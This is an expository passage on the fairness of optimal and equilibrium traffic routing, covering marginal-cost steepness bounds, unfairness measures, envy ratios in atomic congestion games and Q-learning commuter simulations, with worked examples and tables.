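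Average delay can stay low because a link slows down noticeably only when it is almost full. In one of the delay functions, the time a packet spends at a link is 1/(capacity − load), plus a fixed time for the signal to travel. For a link that can send 20,000 packets a second, the first part is 0.1 milliseconds at half load and 1 millisecond at 95% load. If the signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel, users will hardly notice the difference. But at 95% load the link has almost no room for extra traffic if another link fails, which is why many operators keep their backbone links well below half full.

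The average delay and the peak load don't show whose data arrive late. Qiu and colleagues calculated the traffic on every link, so they could also have reported the delay between each pair of cities and checked whether the slowest connections were the ones that crossed overloaded links.

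## Why does the routing with the lowest total time treat identical travellers differently?

At the optimum, people making the same trip can have different travel times because the coordinator equalizes marginal costs, not travel times. A road's marginal cost is the time an extra driver spends on it plus the delay that driver causes everyone else there. If two roads have the same marginal cost but an extra driver delays others more on one, that road must be faster.

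Suppose 2,000 drivers travel between the same two towns. An avenue takes 10 minutes when empty and 2 minutes longer for every hundred drivers on it. A highway takes 30 minutes when empty and 1 minute longer for every hundred drivers. At equilibrium, 1,333 drivers take the avenue, 667 take the highway, and every driver's trip takes about 36.7 minutes.

If a coordinator moves one driver from the avenue to the highway, that driver's own time hardly changes. But the driver was slowing down 1,333 people on the avenue by 1.2 seconds each, a total of about 27 minutes. On the highway, the same driver slows down 667 people by 0.6 seconds each, a total of about 7 minutes, so the move saves 20 minutes overall.

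As more drivers move, the avenue speeds up, the highway slows down and each further move saves less. The coordinator stops when there are 1,000 drivers on each road:

| Road | Driver's own time | Delay to others | Marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avenue | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Highway | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |

Moving one more driver would add 10 minutes to that person's trip and save everyone else 10 minutes in total, so total travel time would not fall. It is now 4.5% lower than at equilibrium, but half the drivers need 10 minutes more than the other half. Those 10 minutes equal the difference in the delay that a driver in each group causes others. In *Selfish Routing*, Roughgarden (2002) calls this delay the "conscientious" part of marginal cost and notes that it is counted in finding the optimum but not the equilibrium.

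The total time depends only on how many drivers take each road, not on which drivers they are, so the coordinator could swap any two drivers without changing it. The coordinator could not give everyone the same time without losing the saving. When both roads are in use, travel times are equal only at equilibrium, and if everyone took the same road, each trip would take 50 minutes.

Jahn and colleagues considered this unequal treatment the main obstacle to using the optimum in navigation systems. At the time, designers computed the optimum to see how efficient traffic could be, but did not regard it as a realistic basis for recommendations.

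### Steepness

How unequal the travel times can become depends on how far a road's marginal cost can exceed its travel time. The steepness γ of a travel-time function t is the largest possible ratio of the two:

γ = largest value of (t(x) + x·t′(x)) ÷ t(x), over all amounts of traffic x > 0.

If the ratio has no largest value, γ is the smallest number that it never exceeds. The ratio also equals 1 + x·t′(x)/t(x), where the second term is roughly the percentage by which travel time rises when traffic grows by 1%. For a class of functions, γ is the highest steepness in the class, or the limit that the steepnesses approach if none is the highest.

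A road whose travel time never changes has γ = 1, because an extra driver delays nobody. On a road with linear travel time ax + b, the ratio is (2ax + b)/(ax + b). It never exceeds 2, and equals 2 if the road takes no time to cross when empty.

For a polynomial with nonnegative coefficients, each term c·xⁱ in the travel time becomes (i + 1)·c·xⁱ in the marginal cost. If the degree is at most p, each term grows by a factor of at most p + 1, and so does their sum. The function xᵖ reaches this factor at every level of traffic, so γ = p + 1 for the whole class.

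The curve planners usually use has degree 4, so γ = 5. But the ratio comes close to 5 only in extreme congestion. It is about 1.52 when traffic equals the road's capacity and 3.8 at twice capacity. The proofs below use the ratio only at the optimum's traffic levels, so if the optimum keeps every road within capacity, 1.52 can replace 5 in all the bounds.

Some functions have no finite γ. If a link's delay is 1/(u − x), where u is its capacity, the ratio is u/(u − x), which equals 2 at half load and 20 at 95% load. For such links, the bounds are useful only if the optimum leaves some capacity free.

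### Compared with the equilibrium

Roughgarden proved that with one origin-destination pair, nobody at the optimum travels more than γ times as long as travellers do at equilibrium. The proof uses only the marginal-cost condition and the fact that the optimum has the lowest total travel time.

Let L be everyone's travel time at equilibrium, and M the marginal cost that all used routes share at the optimum. Travel time is one part of marginal cost, so no trip at the optimum takes longer than M. On the other hand, marginal cost is at most γ times travel time on every road, and therefore on every route, so every trip takes at least M/γ. The average trip at the optimum then also takes at least M/γ. Since this average cannot be higher than L,

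longest trip at the optimum ≤ M ≤ γ · (average trip at the optimum) ≤ γ · L.

For the avenue and the highway, M is 50 minutes and γ is 2. The theorem therefore allows trips of up to 73 minutes, but the longest takes 40 minutes.

A version of Pigou's two roads comes arbitrarily close to the limit. One unit of traffic chooses between a short road, which takes xᵖ hours when it carries x units of traffic, and a long road, which always takes (p + 1)(1 − ε) hours, where ε is a small positive number. At equilibrium everyone uses the short road and travels for 1 hour. At the optimum the short road's marginal cost, (p + 1)xᵖ, equals the long road's, (p + 1)(1 − ε), so xᵖ = 1 − ε. Travellers on the short road then need 1 − ε hours, while those on the long road need (p + 1)(1 − ε) hours, which approaches p + 1 as ε shrinks.

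For p = 1, a share 1 − ε takes the short road and a share ε takes the long one. The total is

(1 − ε)·(1 − ε) + ε·2(1 − ε) = (1 − ε)(1 + ε) = 1 − ε².

The coordinator therefore saves ε², which shrinks to zero as the longest trip approaches twice its equilibrium time. For larger p, the saving is also proportional to ε², and even fewer people take the long road.

| p | ε | Long road (hours) | Share on the long road | Short road (hours) | Total at the optimum |
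|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 (Pigou) | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.80 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 16% | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 4.50 | 2.6% | 0.90 | 0.994 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 4.95 | 0.25% | 0.99 | 0.99994 |

The equilibrium total is 1 in every row. In the last row, two or three of every thousand travellers lose almost 4 hours each so that the others can each arrive 36 seconds earlier. Per thousand travellers, the losses total 9.91 hours and the gains 9.97. A coordinator who looks only at the total accepts this exchange because it saves a little time overall, less than 4 minutes.

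Extreme sacrifices of this kind would be easy to avoid, since leaving everyone on the short road adds almost nothing to the total travel time. In Pigou's original example, where coordination saves 25%, nobody travels longer than before. The theorem gives a worst-case limit, and on these two roads the worst case arises when coordination saves very little time.

Su and colleagues showed that no network with a single pair reaches the limit exactly unless γ is 1. If the longest trip time, M, were γ times the equilibrium time, every inequality in the proof would be an equality, and the average trip would take M/γ. Since no trip is shorter than that, every trip would take M/γ, including the longest, which is impossible unless γ is 1.

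### Compared with other people on the same trip

Correa and colleagues proved that, at the optimum, nobody travels more than γ times as long as anyone else with the same origin and destination, so loaded unfairness is at most γ.

The proof is even shorter than Roughgarden's. All routes used by an origin-destination pair have the same marginal cost M, so each has a travel time between M/γ and M, and the ratio of any two travel times is at most γ. The proof doesn't use the equilibrium, and other pairs affect it only through the traffic they put on the roads, so the bound holds in networks with any number of pairs, each with its own M.

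Unlike Roughgarden's limit, this one can be reached exactly. On Pigou's roads, half the travellers need an hour and half need 30 minutes, a ratio of 2. Correa and colleagues show how to reach the limit for any other function. They pair a road that has that function with a road whose constant time equals the first road's marginal cost at half the traffic, so the optimum splits the traffic evenly. If the first road takes x⁴ hours, the constant road takes 5/16 of an hour. Half the travellers then need 18.75 minutes and the other half need 3.75 minutes.

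With a single pair, the bound also implies that the longest trip at the optimum takes at most γ times as long as the longest trip in any other routing, including a min-max routing. The longest trip at the optimum takes at most γ times as long as the shortest, and therefore at most γ times the average. No other routing has a lower average, and a routing's average never exceeds its longest trip. This result is stronger than Roughgarden's theorem, which compares the optimum only with the equilibrium.

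Selfish routing gives a better guarantee. With a single pair, its longest trip exceeds that of a min-max routing by at most the price of anarchy. Roughgarden showed that the price of anarchy can never be higher than γ, and for polynomials it is considerably lower:

| Degree p | Worst case for the optimum (γ) | Worst case for the equilibrium (price of anarchy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.63 |
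| 3 | 4 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 11 | 3.51 |

Each number is the highest possible ratio between the longest trip in the routing and the longest trip in a min-max routing. Someone who worries mainly about the worst-off traveller, and knows only the degree of the network's travel-time functions, has more reason to prefer selfish routing to the routing with the lowest total time. On a particular network the routing with the lowest total time may still be better, as it is for everyone in Braess's network with the extra link.

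### A few slow travellers or a few fast ones

Loaded unfairness is the same whether one person in a thousand has the slow trip or nearly everyone does. Average unfairness, the average time divided by the shortest, distinguishes these cases. Su and colleagues proved that it is also at most γ at the optimum, for any number of pairs. This follows from the bound on loaded unfairness, because the average time cannot exceed the longest.

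Average unfairness can come arbitrarily close to γ, which requires nearly everyone to take nearly γ times as long as the fastest travellers. Consider two roads. At some level of traffic, the first has a marginal cost close to γ times its travel time. The second has a constant travel time equal to that marginal cost. The coordinator fills the first road to that level and puts everyone else on the second. If the number of travellers then grows, all the newcomers also go on the second road, so the fast group becomes a tiny minority.

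The bridge and freeway in Youn and colleagues' version of Pigou's example work the same way, because the coordinator never sends more than 5 drivers over the bridge. Average unfairness is 1.95 with 100 drivers and 1.995 with 1,000. The limit for linear functions is 2.

The measures differ more when a road's travel time rises more steeply with traffic. In the next table, the short road takes x⁴ hours when x thousand people use it, so γ is 5. The long road always takes the time shown.

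| Long road (hours) | Travellers | On the long road at the optimum | Loaded unfairness | Equilibrium unfairness | Average unfairness | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.95 | 1,000 | 0.25% | 5 | 4.95 | 1.01 | 1.00006 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 33% | 5 | 1 | 2.33 | 2.15 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 93% | 5 | 1 | 4.73 | 1.06 |

With the 4.95-hour road, the coordinator badly harms a few people. With 10,000 travellers and the one-hour road, the coordinator harms nobody, because everyone would have needed an hour at equilibrium. But 93% of the travellers still need an hour, while the rest arrive in 12 minutes.

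A price of anarchy close to 1 does not rule out either situation. In the case where it is 1.00006, coordination barely reduces total travel time, yet the routing that achieves this reduction has the highest loaded unfairness that the travel-time functions allow.

### When the optimum is fair

The optimum can be fair even when γ is large. If every road takes a·x⁴ hours, with a different a for each road, γ is 5. Marginal cost is then 5 times travel time on every road, so the optimum is the same as the equilibrium.

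Inequality arises when roads differ in the ratio of marginal cost to travel time. Suppose one of two parallel roads takes x hours and the other x² hours. Marginal cost is twice the travel time on the first road and three times the travel time on the second. Marginal costs are equal at the optimum, so trips on the first road take 3/2 times as long. In general, loaded unfairness is at most the highest such ratio on any road divided by the lowest, both measured at the optimum's traffic. For the avenue and the highway, the ratios are 50/30 and 50/40, so the bound is 4/3, which is also the actual loaded unfairness.

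The worst mixtures combine a steep road with one of constant travel time, where the ratio is 1. Many real trips offer a similar choice between a short route through crowded streets and a long one on a highway with room to spare. Roughgarden's proof that his bound is the best possible uses a constant road, so it assumes that the class of functions includes the constants. His thesis shows that it is enough for the class to contain one function that is positive on an empty road, because replacing Pigou's two single roads with chains of roads then comes arbitrarily close to the worst case. A long chain of nearly empty roads has an almost constant travel time, and in the worst case for equilibrium unfairness the slow route is nearly empty.

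Even roads with very different ratios can produce a fair optimum if each trip combines them. For example, when two copies of Pigou's roads lie end to end, the coordinator can send every traveller down the short road once. Roughgarden uses this network to show that selfish routing can leave everyone worse off even where Braess's paradox does not occur. Closing roads would not help, so the travellers need someone to coordinate their routes.

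### Roughgarden's bound fails with two groups

Roughgarden stated his theorem for a single origin-destination pair. It fails in a network with two pairs and linear travel times, contrary to Su and colleagues' remark that it extends to several pairs.

The network has the same shape as their example with origins A and B, but different travel times. A is a city with one unit of commuters, and B is a village with δ units, where δ is less than 1/2. Everyone works in the same place. Villagers have only one road to work, which takes x hours when it carries x units of traffic. City residents can take a direct road of their own, which also takes x hours when it carries x units, or drive 1 hour to the village and continue on the village road.

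At equilibrium, all city residents take the direct road and need 1 hour. Going through the village would take them 1 + δ hours. The villagers have their road to themselves and need δ hours.

Now suppose the coordinator sends y units of city traffic through the village. The total travel time is

(1 − y)² + y + (δ + y)².

The terms are the time spent on the direct road, on the way to the village, and on the village road. Setting the derivative to zero gives 4y + 2δ − 1 = 0, so y = 1/4 − δ/2. The village road then carries δ + y units, and the villagers' trip takes 1/4 + δ/2 hours.

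With δ = 0.1, a fifth of the city traffic goes through the village, and the villagers' trip takes 18 minutes (0.3 hours) instead of 6. Equilibrium unfairness is 3, although γ is only 2. This routing is optimal because both routes have the same marginal cost. It is 2·0.8 = 1.6 on the direct road, which carries 0.8 units, and 1 + 2·0.3 = 1.6 on the route through the village.

| Villagers (δ) | Village trip at equilibrium (hours) | Village trip at the optimum (hours) | Equilibrium unfairness | Loaded unfairness | Price of anarchy |
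|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 1.56 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.63 | 1.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.255 | 25.5 | 1.66 | 1.14 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.2505 | 250.5 | 1.67 | 1.14 |

The villagers' ratio is 1/(4δ) + 1/2, which exceeds 2 when δ is below 1/6 and grows without limit as the village gets smaller. So with several pairs, neither γ nor any other finite number limits equilibrium unfairness, even for linear functions.

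Su and colleagues state that loaded, equilibrium and average unfairness have the same worst case, γ, over networks with any number of pairs. This is correct for loaded and average unfairness, since those proofs treat each pair separately, but it is correct for equilibrium unfairness only when everyone makes the same trip.

Roughgarden's proof fails for two pairs at the step that compares totals. With one pair, the travellers' total time at the optimum cannot exceed their total at equilibrium, but with two pairs this is guaranteed only for the combined total. When δ is 0.1, the villagers' total triples from 0.01 to 0.03, but the city's falls from 1 to 0.9, so the combined total still falls by about 8%.

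The villagers also differ from the few travellers whom the coordinator sends down a long road in the single-pair examples, because the villagers stay on their usual road and all take equally long. Their trip is slower because the coordinator has filled that road with other people's traffic. A limit on loaded unfairness would not necessarily protect them, since the highest value in the table, 1.67, reflects inequality entirely among city residents.

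A weaker version of Roughgarden's bound survives. Within each pair, the longest trip at the optimum is still at most γ times the pair's average. The pair's total at the optimum is at most everyone's total at the optimum, which is at most everyone's total at equilibrium. Combining these gives

longest trip of a pair at the optimum ≤ (γ/s) · (the pair's travel time at equilibrium),

where s is the pair's share of total travel time at equilibrium. With linear functions, members of a pair that accounts for half the total travel at most 4 times as long as before. The villagers account for about 1% when δ is 0.1, so the formula allows their trip to become about 200 times as long. The actual factor of 3 is far lower, but the guarantee is very weak for small groups.

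Harm to a small group can also go unnoticed in a figure for the whole network. Even if only 1% of drivers took much longer than at equilibrium, everyone in a group as small as the village could be among them. A planner can detect such harm only by comparing each pair's travel times at the optimum with its time at equilibrium.

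## Does equal treatment survive when travellers are counted one by one?

People making the same trip take equally long at equilibrium only because no single traveller slows down the road they join. A lorry does slow down a narrow road, so its driver may gain nothing by switching to it from a slower one. Identical travellers can then have different travel times at equilibrium, even when the total travel time is the lowest possible.

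### Rosenthal's model

Rosenthal's *The Network Equilibrium Problem in Integers* replaces the fluid with a fixed number of travellers, each of whom sends one unit of traffic along a single route. A road's travel time t(x) then depends on a whole number of users x. Travellers considering a change of route now have to count themselves, because anyone who joins a road with x users takes t(x + 1) to cross it.

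Rosenthal (1973) proved in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria* that an equilibrium always exists. We can show this by adding up t(1) + t(2) + … + t(x) for every road, where x is the number of users on that road. A traveller who leaves a road lowers this sum by t(x), the time they were spending there. Joining another road raises it by t(x + 1), the time they will spend there. So a switch that saves someone five minutes lowers the sum by five minutes. The number of possible routings is finite, so if travellers keep making such switches one at a time, they must eventually reach a routing where no one can save time by switching.

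In the fluid model all equilibria have the same total travel time, but when travellers are counted one by one the totals can differ. Suppose two travellers choose between a road that takes 10x minutes when x travellers use it and one that takes 10x + 10. If both use the faster road, each needs 20 minutes, and neither gains by switching because the other road would also take 20. If they split up, one needs 10 minutes and the other 20, and again neither gains by switching. The equal routing therefore takes 40 minutes in total, 10 more than the unequal one, and it helps nobody because the slower traveller needs 20 minutes either way.

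### One traveller too many

Gollapudi and colleagues study a network where inequality is unavoidable at equilibrium. In this network, n ≥ 3 travellers each choose one of n − 1 identical roads from the same origin to the same destination. A road with x users takes xᵈ minutes to travel.

There is one more traveller than there are roads, so at least two people must share. If a road were empty, one of them could switch to it and travel alone. At equilibrium, therefore, every road is used, with two travellers sharing one road and everyone else travelling alone. The two who share need 2ᵈ minutes and the others need 1. Neither of the two can save time by switching, because any other road would also take 2ᵈ minutes once they joined it.

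This routing is also the optimum. The total time spent on a road with x users, x·xᵈ, grows by more with each added user, so the total across all roads is lowest when the travellers spread out as evenly as possible. The price of anarchy is therefore 1, while the envy ratio, the longest travel time divided by the shortest among people with the same choice of routes, is 2ᵈ. For d = 4, the degree of the curve planners usually use, the two people who share a road each take 16 times as long as everyone else.

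The inequality would look much smaller under the average unfairness measure that Su and colleagues propose for the fluid model. With 101 travellers, 100 roads and d = 1, the envy ratio is 2, but the average trip takes only 2% longer than the fastest.

The inequality also shrinks when roads carry more people. Suppose each road has k users except one, which has k + 1. Nobody gains by leaving the fuller road, so this is an equilibrium, and its envy ratio is ((k + 1)/k)ᵈ.

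| Users on the other roads (k) | Envy ratio, d = 1 | Envy ratio, d = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 5.06 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 1.004 |

The fluid model's equal travel times are a good approximation for cars on a busy street, but a poor one for a handful of heavy lorries or a few large data transfers that compete for the same links.

### The largest possible envy ratio

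Gollapudi and colleagues proved that, at any equilibrium, the worst-case ratio between the travel times of two people making the same trip is 2ᵈ when travel-time functions are polynomials of degree at most d with nonnegative coefficients. Suppose Ann and Ben make the same trip, and Ann considers switching to Ben's route. Each road on it that she does not already use would go from x users to x + 1. Ben already uses it, so x is at least 1 and x + 1 is at most 2x. Doubling the traffic multiplies a polynomial travel time by at most 2ᵈ, so Ben's route would take Ann at most 2ᵈ times as long as it takes Ben now. At equilibrium she cannot gain by switching, so her current route also takes at most 2ᵈ times as long as his.

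At the optimum the envy ratio can be almost twice as high, up to 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1. To prove this, we again move Ann to Ben's route, but now we track the total travel time. On the roads she leaves, the total falls by at least the time she spent there. On each road she joins, the total rises from x·t(x) to (x + 1)·t(x + 1), an increase of at most 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 times t(x), Ben's original time on that road. If Ann's trip took more than 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 times as long as Ben's, the move would lower the total, which is impossible at the optimum.

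Examples with just two travellers and two roads can come arbitrarily close to this limit. For d = 1, suppose the roads take 10x and 10x + 19 minutes, where x is the number of travellers on the road. If both travellers take the faster road, each travels for 20 minutes, for a total of 40. If they split up, one travels for 10 minutes and the other for 29, for a total of 39. The coordinator therefore splits them up, which saves one minute in total but makes one trip almost three times as long as the other.

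| Degree d | Equilibrium, negligible travellers | Equilibrium, counted one by one | Optimum, negligible travellers | Optimum, counted one by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 5 | 31 |

The table gives the worst case for each degree d. When each traveller is negligible, the worst case for the optimum is d + 1, which grows far more slowly with d than the worst case for the optimum when travellers are counted individually.

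Chakrabarty, Mehta and colleagues (2005), in *Fairness and Optimality in Congestion Games*, had already proved the limit of 3 for roads whose travel time is proportional to the number of users. They used it to compare the optimum with what they call a fair routing, which makes the longest trip as short as possible, then the second longest, and so on. When everyone has the same start and destination, the total travel time of the ten slowest travellers, or any other number of the slowest, is at most three times as long at the optimum as in the fair routing. This is useful because the fair routing is NP-hard to find, whereas a standard method for sending goods through a network at the lowest cost finds the optimum quickly.

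### The price of a lower envy ratio

Suppose 101 travellers choose among 100 roads, each of which takes 10x minutes when x travellers use it. A coordinator who tries to reduce envy below what an equilibrium allows gets poor results in this network.

| Routing | Travel times | Envy ratio | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium and optimum | 99 people need 10 minutes, 2 need 20 | 2 | 1,030 |
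| Two or three people per used road | 98 need 20, 3 need 30 | 1.5 | 2,050 |
| Three or four people per used road | 93 need 30, 8 need 40 | 1.33 | 3,110 |
| Everyone on one road | 101 need 1,010 | 1 | 102,010 |

An envy ratio below 2 rules out roads with a single user, because some travellers must share a road and sharing takes at least twice as long as travelling alone. Everyone then needs at least 20 minutes, which is as long as the slowest trip at equilibrium. Perfect equality requires the same number of people on every used road. Since 101 is prime, all the travellers must then take one road, and the trip lasts almost 17 hours. Few travellers, if any, would prefer any of the lower rows to the first.

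Gollapudi and colleagues show more generally that, with linear functions and enough travellers, keeping the envy ratio below 1.1 can make the total travel time almost 11 times the optimum. The more equal routings also leave roads empty. Anyone who moved to an empty road would arrive sooner and speed up the road they left, so to maintain such a routing, a coordinator would have to forbid a change that harms nobody.

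Limits on the envy ratio that lie between the two worst cases, 2 and 3 for linear functions, increase the total travel time less. Suppose two travellers can choose between roads that take 10x and 10x + 11 minutes when x travellers use them. If they split up, they need 10 and 21 minutes, so the envy ratio is 2.1 and the total is 31. A coordinator who wants a ratio of at most 2 must put both on the faster road, which raises the total to 40. As the 11 shrinks towards 10, the increase approaches a third, so no method can guarantee both an envy ratio of at most 2 and a total within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the optimum.

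The best equilibrium, the one with the lowest total, comes fairly close. For linear functions, its envy ratio is at most 2 and its total is at most 1.577 times the optimum. For polynomials of degree d, its total is at most d + 1 times the optimum. Gollapudi and colleagues take these bounds on the total from earlier work on general congestion games, and note that the true worst case for road networks may be lower. The guarantees apply to the best equilibrium, and travellers left to themselves may settle on another.

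Vehicles of different sizes make equal treatment harder still. Lee, Abate and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Coordination in Strategic Scheduling*, study jobs on identical machines, which behave like vehicles on identical parallel roads where travel time equals the total weight on the road. They look for an equilibrium in which vehicles of equal weight take equally long. On two roads, this is possible for a lorry of weight 2 and two cars of weight 1, with the lorry on one road and the cars on the other, but not for three identical cars. Lee and colleagues proved that deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is NP-complete in general, although it is easy to find an equilibrium alone or to give equal weights equal times alone. The problem becomes easy if heavier vehicles must also have strictly longer trips than lighter ones, because this leaves far fewer assignments to check.

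### Sharing out the slow routes

Envy falls if each participant has several trips and the coordinator gives each one a mix of fast and slow routes. Suppose two delivery firms each send two lorries over three identical roads, and each road takes 10x minutes when x lorries use it. Two lorries share a road and need 20 minutes, while the other two have a road each and need 10. If one firm gets both fast trips, its lorries average 10 minutes and the other firm's average 20. If each firm gets one fast trip and one slow trip, both average 15.

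Gollapudi and colleagues extend this to any number of firms with w lorries each. Their method first finds a routing for the individual lorries, then sorts the routes from fastest to slowest and deals them out to the firms in turn, like cards. The traffic on each road does not change, so neither does the total. If the original envy ratio was at most β, the ratio between the firms' averages is at most

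1 + (β − 1)/w.

This is because a firm's fastest route is at least as fast as any other firm's second fastest, its second fastest is at least as fast as the other firm's third, and so on. Only the firm's slowest route and the other firm's fastest are left unmatched, so the possible disadvantage is the gap between those two, spread over w trips. At an equilibrium with d = 4, the limit falls from 16 for one lorry to 4.75 for four and 2 for fifteen.

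The firms' averages become more equal, but the drivers' times do not. Firms may also want to reroute their own lorries, because a firm that controls several cares about the delays they cause each other. Rosenthal showed that when participants control more than one unit of traffic, there may be no equilibrium in which each commits to definite routes.

Commuters can instead take turns on the slow routes from day to day. If the 101 travellers rotate over 101 days, each averages 10.2 minutes, and nobody has to make a 17-hour trip.

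*Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy* reports that, in simulations of Barcelona, half the rotation cycles needed to equalise everyone's average travel time took 11 days or less, but 5% took more than 90. However, a simple rule that gives the slower routes to the drivers who have been luckiest so far left less than 7% of the initial inequity after 10 days in Barcelona, Anaheim and Sioux Falls.

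### An experiment on New York's roads

Gollapudi and colleagues also tested their method on a map of New York City. They divided the city into 8 regions, generated the same demand between every pair of regions, and gave each pair 10 candidate routes. They modelled travel times with the curve planners usually use, adjusting it until the equilibrium times roughly matched those of online navigation services.

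For single trips, their method lets travellers switch routes until nobody can gain by switching. They compared it with two simpler methods that assign routes to travellers one at a time and never change them. Greedy gives each traveller the route that is fastest at that moment, much as navigation services do. Marginal-Greedy picks the route that adds least to the total travel time of all travellers.

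| Method | Extra time of the most envious traveller |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 3% |
| Greedy | 33% |
| Marginal-Greedy | 116% |

The equilibrium was much fairer than Greedy, and its total travel time was typically only 1% to 2% higher. When each participant had several trips and the method assigned the routes, the 3% quickly fell to nearly zero.

An extra 3% is far below the theoretical limit of 16 times, as expected on roads with many users. Greedy probably does worse because a route that was fastest for an early traveller can fill up later, and Greedy does not move that traveller to a better one. However, the demand was artificial, and the comparison is only between the three methods, so it does not show how far any of them is from the optimum.

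The results also assume accurate travel-time predictions. Gollapudi and colleagues proved that if true times differ from predictions by a factor of up to 1.1 in either direction, the envy ratio can be up to 1.21 times its predicted value. The most envious traveller's predicted gap of 3% could then become about 25%.

### The longest trip and the total

The envy ratio compares only travellers who make the same trip. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias also included travellers who make different trips, and compared how much selfish routing can increase the total travel time with how much it can increase the longest travel time.

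For linear functions, the price of anarchy is at most 5/2, and three travellers are enough to reach it. Each has a main road and a side road of their own, and every road takes as many minutes as it has users. If all three use their own roads, each needs 2 minutes. Each can also take a detour over the other two travellers' main roads and one of their side roads. If everyone takes the detour, each main road has two users and each side road has one, so every trip takes 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 minutes. A traveller who returned to their own roads would be the third user of the main road and the second of the side road, and would still need 5 minutes.

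All three travellers take equally long here, so the worst possible price of anarchy can occur without any inequality. The network with one traveller too many has a price of anarchy of 1 but a high envy ratio. The three travellers here are also indifferent between the detour and their own roads. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) proved in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that this indifference holds in every equilibrium that reaches the worst case, so a small incentive could be enough to make people leave such an equilibrium.

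The longest trip has no such fixed limit. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias derive its bound from the bound on the total. Suppose again that every road takes as many minutes as it has users, and let M be the longest trip, in minutes, in a min-max routing. The slowest traveller at equilibrium could switch to their route in that routing, which has at most M roads. If the numbers of users on those roads at equilibrium add up to S, the route would take the traveller at most S + M minutes, so their current trip takes at most that long.

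Those S users spend at least S²/M minutes on these roads, even if they spread out evenly. But with N travellers, everyone's total at equilibrium is at most 5/2·N·M. Therefore S is at most M·√(5N/2), and

longest trip at equilibrium ≤ (1 + √(5N/2)) · M.

The table compares this limit with the ratio in their network of one long-distance traveller and many local ones.

| Travellers | Limit for the total | Limit for the longest trip | Ratio for the longest trip in their network |
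|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 2.5 | 16.1 | 10 |
| 993 | 2.5 | 50.8 | 32 |
| 9,901 | 2.5 | 158.3 | 100 |

If everyone makes the same trip, the limits for the total and for the longest trip are almost the same. The limit for the longest trip is 2.5. For N travellers, the limit for the total is (5N − 2)/(2N + 1), which is 2.29 for ten travellers and approaches 2.5 as N grows.

Steeper functions widen the gap between different trips. For polynomials of degree p, the limit for the total still does not depend on the number of travellers, but the ratio for the longest trip can grow like N^(p/(p+1)). With p = 4, a road of 81 stretches with two local travellers on each is enough to make one long-distance trip take 6,561 minutes, more than four days, instead of 81. The 162 local travellers need 81 minutes either way.

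## Do travellers who adapt at different speeds end up with equal travel times?

At equilibrium, people making the same trip take equally long because each has found a fastest route. The definition of equilibrium leaves out how they find it and how long that takes. When a city opens a new metro line, some passengers switch in the first week and others keep using their old route for months.

In the simplified Amsterdam metro, travel times can differ a lot between travellers who adapt quickly and those who adapt slowly. Before the North–South line opened, the trip from West took 62 minutes. The first traveller from West to switch to the new line would need about 38 minutes. When half of them have switched, the new route takes 40.5 minutes and the old one 56.8. Once all of them have switched, everyone needs 43.5 minutes. Comparing only the two equilibria shows the fall from 62 to 43.5 minutes,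 but not the temporary 16-minute gap between those who have switched and those who haven't.

If one group always adapts faster than another, the same people could consistently have shorter travel times. Michailidis and colleagues tested this in simulations of the Amsterdam metro and the two-origin Braess network.

### Learning by trial and error

Their simulated travellers use Q-learning, a simple method by which a computer program improves its choices through experience. Each traveller keeps an estimate of how long each available route takes, and repeats three steps on every trip:

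1. With probability ε, the exploration rate, the traveller picks a route at random. Otherwise they take the route with the lowest estimate.
2. Everyone travels at once, and the resulting traffic determines how long each route takes.
3. The traveller corrects the estimate for the route they have just used:

new estimate = old estimate + α · (time just experienced − old estimate).

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. If a traveller expects a trip to take 30 minutes and it takes 40, the new estimate is 32 minutes with α = 0.2. With α = 1 it is 40 minutes, and earlier trips have no effect on it. The full rule also adds a discounted estimate for future trips, but when travel times are steady, this raises the estimates of all routes equally and does not change their ranking.

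Estimates for other routes do not change. A traveller who once found a train packed may therefore avoid that route long after the crowd has gone, until they happen to pick it again at random.

### The price of learning

To measure efficiency while people are still learning, Michailidis and colleagues define

price of learning at time t = expected total travel time at time t ÷ total travel time at the optimum.

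The total is an expected value because exploration makes some choices random. Unlike the price of anarchy, the price of learning changes from trip to trip, and it can be the higher or the lower of the two. In the metro before 2018, the price of anarchy is 1, but the price of learning would be 1.13 if travellers from East chose between their two routes at random. In the Braess network with the extra link, the price of anarchy is 1.33, but the price of learning would be 1.04 if everyone chose among the three routes at random.

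Each simulation had 200 travellers, half from each origin, who made 10,000 trips. Michailidis and colleagues ran each simulation 40 times with different random numbers. Travellers started with random estimates and all had the same exploration rate, which shrank over time. In one set of experiments, both groups had the same learning rate. In the other, the rates averaged 0.2 and their ratio ranged from 5:1 to 1:5. At 5:1, the rates are about 0.33 and 0.07. If a route suddenly becomes faster, a traveller with the higher rate needs two trips on it to correct at least half the error in their estimate, and one with the lower rate needs about ten.

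### Faster learners in the Braess network

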